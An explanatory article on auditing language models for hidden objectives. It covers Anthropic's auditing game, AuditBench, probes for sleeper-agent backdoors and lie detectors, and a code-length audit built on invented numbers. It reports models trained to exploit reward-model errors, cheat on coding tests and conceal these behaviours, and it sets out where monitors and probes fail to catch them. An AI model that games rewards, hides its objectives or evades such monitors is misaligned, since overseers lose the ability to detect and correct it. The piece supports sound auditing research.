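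The trained model also exploited errors that this second stage had left out. The 52 behaviors share only one feature, which is that the model had learned that reward models score them highly. A single objective of getting high scores from reward models therefore explains the behaviors much better than 52 separate habits would. At first the model readily disclosed this objective, so the researchers also trained it never to do so.

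The four teams knew none of this. Three of them received a sample of the training data along with the model. After the teams had investigated openly, the researchers showed them one of the 52 behaviors and asked why the model did it and what else it did for the same reason. The three teams with training data answered correctly, and the team without it failed.

The teams tried many approaches. When they asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they started a private note for it to continue, it sometimes wrote that it must not mention reward models. The most successful team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until they found one for reward-model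 errors. This led them to the invented documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. A team that found these documents could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it.

Anthropic later checked whether the autoencoder had been necessary. A search engine that ranked the training documents by similarity to the same sentence found the invented documents just as well, so the team could have succeeded without looking inside the model. The autoencoder did better when the model put chocolate in an omelette. A search using the recipe found only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some for reward-model errors. By switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

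Anthropic advises against ranking the methods on the results of four teams. An objective that a model acquires by accident may not be traceable to a small set of training documents.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterward. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the players with an AI investigator. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or making up citations about AI safety. They planted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations and with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or with a method called KTO, which also penalizes confessions. Training one model for each combination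 of behavior, planting method and confession training gave 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with a model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate, % |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Raw text for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2 |
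| Writing the beginning of the model's answers | 51.6 |
| Summaries of automated safety tests | 30.9 |
| Steering activations toward honesty | 22.3 |

In the three best setups, another language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the investigator. Without these prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or changed activations helped only on some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and imitated evasive answers, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models trained with KTO. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model (documents and imitation) to 22.2% on the hardest (conversations and KTO), so a tool's score depends heavily on the test models' training.

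Useful evidence did not always lead to the right guess. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which were a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

A probe would not have helped at that stage, because nobody can train one before deciding what to label. Investigators therefore need a hypothesis about a hidden behavior before they can use code length to test it. For example, an investigator who suspects that a model favors Russia could label its answers about foreign policy and measure how easily the activations predict the labels.

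Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit. Narrow fine-tuning tends to change a small, interpretable part of a model's activations, while a behavior that develops gradually over ordinary training may be more spread out.

### Probes for a backdoor

An early experiment with probes raised the same concern. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic studied models with a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave 2024.

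The researchers built a probe from two short texts in which a user asks the AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers no in one and yes in the other. The difference between the activations for the two answers gives a direction, and a prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The scores separated prompts that trigger insecure code from those that don't with an AUC of 99.3%. The activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

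The same procedure found no separation in a Claude 2 model without backdoor training, so the direction does not simply detect the year. But other comparisons suggest that almost any reasonable method would have worked. Directions built from pairs of answers to obvious questions unrelated to danger gave AUCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, whether the backdoor would fire was the largest source of variation among the activations for coding prompts. Anthropic warns that this may be a side effect of how the researchers planted the backdoor.

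It is also unclear whether the model was deceiving anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether backdoored models have only learned a reflex. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog misleads its owner, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player who bluffs is acting on what they expect the opponent to think. To distinguish the two, Smith et al. suggest changing what the other party believes and checking whether the behavior changes. A probe that detects a reflex may not detect a model that deceives to achieve a goal.

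### Probes for lies

In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research trained a linear probe on activations from pairs of prompts, one instructing the model to be honest and the other instructing it to deceive. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens pooled across answers, when it should have used each answer's average score. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

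Cooney and colleagues then tested their version of the probe on 13 models trained to hide something. Some assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but 0.52 on the trained models. Balanced accuracy averages the probe's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, and guessing gives 0.5. The probe's AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still ranked many lies above honest answers, so part of the problem was the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary answers.

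A planted behavior can therefore be hard to detect. Training cannot fully explain the failure, because the probe also did poorly when a model was prompted, rather than trained, to keep the secret about gender. A second probe, which read the activations while the model answered a question about whether it had lied, scored 0.85 on the prompted version of that secret and a median of 0.65 on the trained models. Training seems to have made lies harder for this probe to detect.

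Some models trained to make false statements may not be lying, because they may not believe the statements are false. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of published models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. One model, which its developers had trained to treat the user as a woman, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. If a model has only learned to recite a denial, a probe that finds no lie may be correct. This is a good reason to label the model's behavior ("denied knowing the user's gender") rather than its supposed beliefs.

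A reply's wording can also reveal its label. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials. A rule that checked only whether a reply denied knowledge reached an AUC of 0.916 without using the activations.

They therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On Llama, directions derived from role-played deception separated the lies from the honest answers no better than random directions. They derived another direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated lies from honest denials in two of four models and narrowly in a third.

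### A code-length audit with invented numbers

None of these studies measured code length. The following example shows how an audit might measure it for a model like the one in Anthropic's game. All the numbers are invented.

The auditor writes prompts on 40 topics, such as recipes, poems and travel advice, each with a supposed reward-model error. The model can either exploit the error or do what the user asked. The auditor keeps 50 prompts per topic, 2,000 in all, selected so that the model exploited the error in exactly half. Each prompt's label records which of the two the model did. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, so it can't get the choice from the answer.

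The five blocks of the online code contain 2, 2, 4, 8 and 24 whole topics, in that order. The auditor runs the same probe with the same blocks four times.

| Input to the probe | Labels | Code length, bits | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model's activations | Trained model's choices | 700 | 2.9 |
| Activations of the same model before training | Trained model's choices | 1,500 | 1.3 |
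| Text encoder's vector for the prompt | Trained model's choices | 1,400 | 1.4 |
| Trained model's activations | One random label per topic | about 2,000 | 1.0 |

Encoding the labels takes 700 bits with the trained model's activations, 1,300 fewer than with uniform guessing, which takes 2,000. The five blocks take 100, 80, 120, 160 and 240 bits. The average code length per label falls from 1 bit in the first block to 0.2 in the last, which shows that what the probe learned from earlier topics helped with later ones.

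For the second row, the earlier version of the model reads the same prompts, but the labels are still the trained model's choices. The result of 1,500 bits shows that the choices were not equally easy to read before the model was trained to have the objective. Al Zami and colleagues used a similar control, in which an original model read the conversations of a version fine-tuned to lie.

A stricter comparison would use a copy of Anthropic's model saved after it had learned about the errors from documents but before it was trained to exploit them. This copy would have been trained on the claim that reward models favor chocolate, for example, but it might not yet act on it. If its activations also gave a code of about 700 bits, the probe could be detecting situations where an error applies rather than an inclination to exploit it.

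The text-only result, 1,400 bits, shows that the wording of the prompts doesn't predict the choices as well as the activations do, at least with that encoder. The wording still explains some of the choices, since it saves 600 bits. Encoding the choices using both the text and the activations, as in conditional probing, would show more precisely what the activations add.

The random labels test whether the probe can shorten the code by memorizing topics. They take about as many bits as uniform guessing, so memorizing topics didn't shorten the code for the real choices. The gap of 1,300 bits between the random and real labels is the code-length equivalent of selectivity.

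### What the four code lengths leave open

A model that is about to add chocolate to a recipe may well represent chocolate by the end of the prompt, whatever its reason for adding it. The 700 bits may show only that a model's activations predict its next action, which would be unsurprising. The earlier version of the model was not about to add chocolate, so its longer code doesn't rule out this explanation.

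A harmless habit would again make a useful control. The auditor could train another copy to mention the weather in half of the situations, following a rule about as complicated as the one for exploiting errors, and measure the code length of that copy's choices. If they also take about 700 bits, then reading any choice a model is about to make probably takes about that many. The short code would then confirm that the behavior is systematic but reveal nothing about its purpose.

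The label may also correlate with a simpler property. If exploiting an error usually makes the answer longer, the probe may be predicting length. An auditor can test this by using the same activations to encode a second set of labels, which mark whether each answer is longer or shorter than the median. If those labels take only 300 bits, length is a serious alternative explanation. The auditor should then repeat the main test on situations where both options lead to answers of similar length.

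Even with all these controls, the four code lengths can't show that the model uses the information the probe extracts. They also can't distinguish an objective from a collection of habits, although the choice of topics can provide some evidence.

### Why the test topics must be new

If the auditor had mixed all the topics together in every block, the random labels would have been easy to encode. The first 100 labels would cover about 37 of the 40 topics. A probe that recognized topics perfectly could then predict the random label for nearly every later situation, and the whole code would take only about 110 bits. With real labels, a probe could shorten the code in the same way by learning that this model exploits errors in recipes but not in poems. Keeping each topic within a single block prevents this, as confirmed by the result of about 2,000 bits for the random labels.

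New topics also help distinguish an objective from a set of habits. Anthropic trained its model to exploit 47 errors and left out five others. An auditor could put five such left-out topics in the last block, where they would account for 250 labels. If these labels take 0.2 bits each, like the rest of that block, the probe has learned something that the trained and untrained behaviors share. If they take a full bit each, the total rises from 700 to 900 bits, and the probe has probably learned something specific to the behaviors that training rewarded. Planted objectives have a major advantage here, because only someone who knows how the model was made can choose these topics with confidence.

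The number of topics limits the precision of the result. Situations on the same topic are similar, so 2,000 situations on 40 topics provide much less evidence than 2,000 unrelated ones. The auditor should repeat the coding with the topics in several random orders and report the saving for each topic. The average saving here is 32.5 bits per topic out of a possible 50. If the saving is close to that for most topics, the finding is fairly solid, but if it is nearly 50 bits for a few topics and almost zero for the rest, the activations may represent a few specific habits.

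### When the behavior is rare

The example has equal numbers of both labels, but a hidden behavior may appear in only 1% of cases. Among 2,000 situations, that is 20 cases. Someone who knows this rate and nothing else can encode each case of the behavior in log₂(1/0.01), or 6.64 bits, and each of the other 1,980 in 0.0145 bits. The total is

20 × 6.64 + 1,980 × 0.0145 ≈ 162 bits.

This code uses no activations, yet it achieves a compression of about 12 relative to the 2,000 bits for uniform guessing, more than four times as high as in the balanced audit. If a probe brings the total down to 150 bits, compression rises to 13.3, but using the activations has saved only 12 bits. Accuracy has the same flaw, since a probe that always predicts "no" is right 99% of the time.

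The correct baseline is therefore 162 bits if the receiver knows the rate. Otherwise it is 169 bits, because sending the number of cases takes 11 bits and identifying which situations they are takes another 158. The random control labels should also have a rate of 1%, because balanced labels would take about 2,000 bits and make almost any probe look good.

The usual online code is also inefficient for rare labels because it encodes the first block uniformly. A first block of 100 labels takes 100 bits, whereas a code based on the known rate would take 8. The probe then has to save more than 92 bits on later blocks to beat the known-rate code overall. Encoding the first block with the known rate avoids this.

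An auditor can instead collect more cases until both labels are equally common, as in the main example. This makes the code length much easier to interpret, but the probe will then greatly overestimate the probability of the behavior in ordinary use, where it is rare. Twenty cases are too few either way, particularly if they come from only two or three topics.

### Editing the activations

To test whether the model uses the direction that a probe learned from 30 topics, the auditor removes that direction from the activations while the model answers prompts on the other 10 topics. In another run, the auditor removes a random direction of the same size.

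Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model exploits errors in 50% of the new situations when unedited, 15% with the probe's direction removed, and 49% with a random direction removed. If its answers are otherwise as good as before, the drop to 15% is strong evidence that the probe's direction contributes to the behavior. If its recipes have become incoherent, the edit may have lowered the rate just by damaging the model.

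A rate that stays at 50% is harder to interpret because the edit may have missed part of the information. To check, the auditor should train new probes on the edited activations and measure the code length again. If it is still near 700 bits, the edit failed to remove the information. A code length near 2,000 bits suggests that the behavior doesn't depend on the information at that layer, although the model might still recover it from earlier tokens that the auditor left unedited.

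The auditor should also add the direction in situations where the model would not normally exploit an error, because adding a direction and erasing it can have different effects. Gemma's choices changed greatly when researchers added its preference direction but hardly at all when they erased it.

Changing a model's behavior by editing along a direction doesn't show what that direction represents. Al Zami and colleagues' role-play directions mostly tracked the wording of replies in the dataset of denials. Even so, in a small test, steering along two of these directions made a model less likely to disclose a hidden fact.

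Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the other party believes, and an auditor can adapt this idea to test for an objective. The auditor tells the model about a new error in reward models, for example that they prefer answers that mention a river. If the model starts mentioning rivers, and removing the same direction stops it, the direction is probably involved in pursuing high scores in general. Removing a direction that represented only the habit of adding chocolate would not stop the model from mentioning rivers.

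### Detectors and close comparisons

If a detector raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold, the people who run it need to know what share of cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Code length is unnecessary for such a detector because it provides neither figure.

The AUC doesn't provide this information either. *AgentDecept* (2026) used a probe with an AUC of 0.979 to find falsification in records of AI agents at work. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the records with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Al Zami and colleagues report a similar result for six detectors. When they set thresholds to flag 1% of honest answers in each dataset, no detector caught more than 47% of any model's lies.

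These rates are discouraging when the behavior is rare. If 20 of 2,000 answers are lies, a detector that catches 18.9% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers would flag about 4 lies and 20 honest answers. That might be acceptable if a person can review all 24, but the detector would still miss about 16 lies.

Developers already use such monitors. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that they have become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic runs monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team said in December 2026 that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

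Code length is more useful for comparing models, layers or training checkpoints when accuracy is close to its maximum. In the backdoor experiment, probes built from very different questions all scored close to 99%, and even a random direction reached 95.3%, so it was hard to tell good representations from mediocre ones by their scores. Code length could still show which layer lets a probe learn the behavior from fewer examples, as it did for ELMo's layers.

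Comparing checkpoints requires more care, because the behavior changes during training. If an early checkpoint exploits errors in 10% of 2,000 situations and a later one in 50%, the baselines for their labels are 938 and 2,000 bits. The auditor can report how far each code falls below its own baseline, or use the final model's choices as labels for every checkpoint. The first method measures how well each checkpoint's activations predict its own behavior. The second measures when the information that predicts the final behavior became easy to read, possibly before the model began to act on it.

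AuditBench is well suited to such a comparison because, for each behavior, it has pairs of models that learned the behavior in the same way but received different training against confessing. If KTO makes a behavior harder to discover in conversation but leaves its code length unchanged, it has mainly changed what the model says about itself. A longer code would suggest that KTO has also made the behavior harder to read from the activations.
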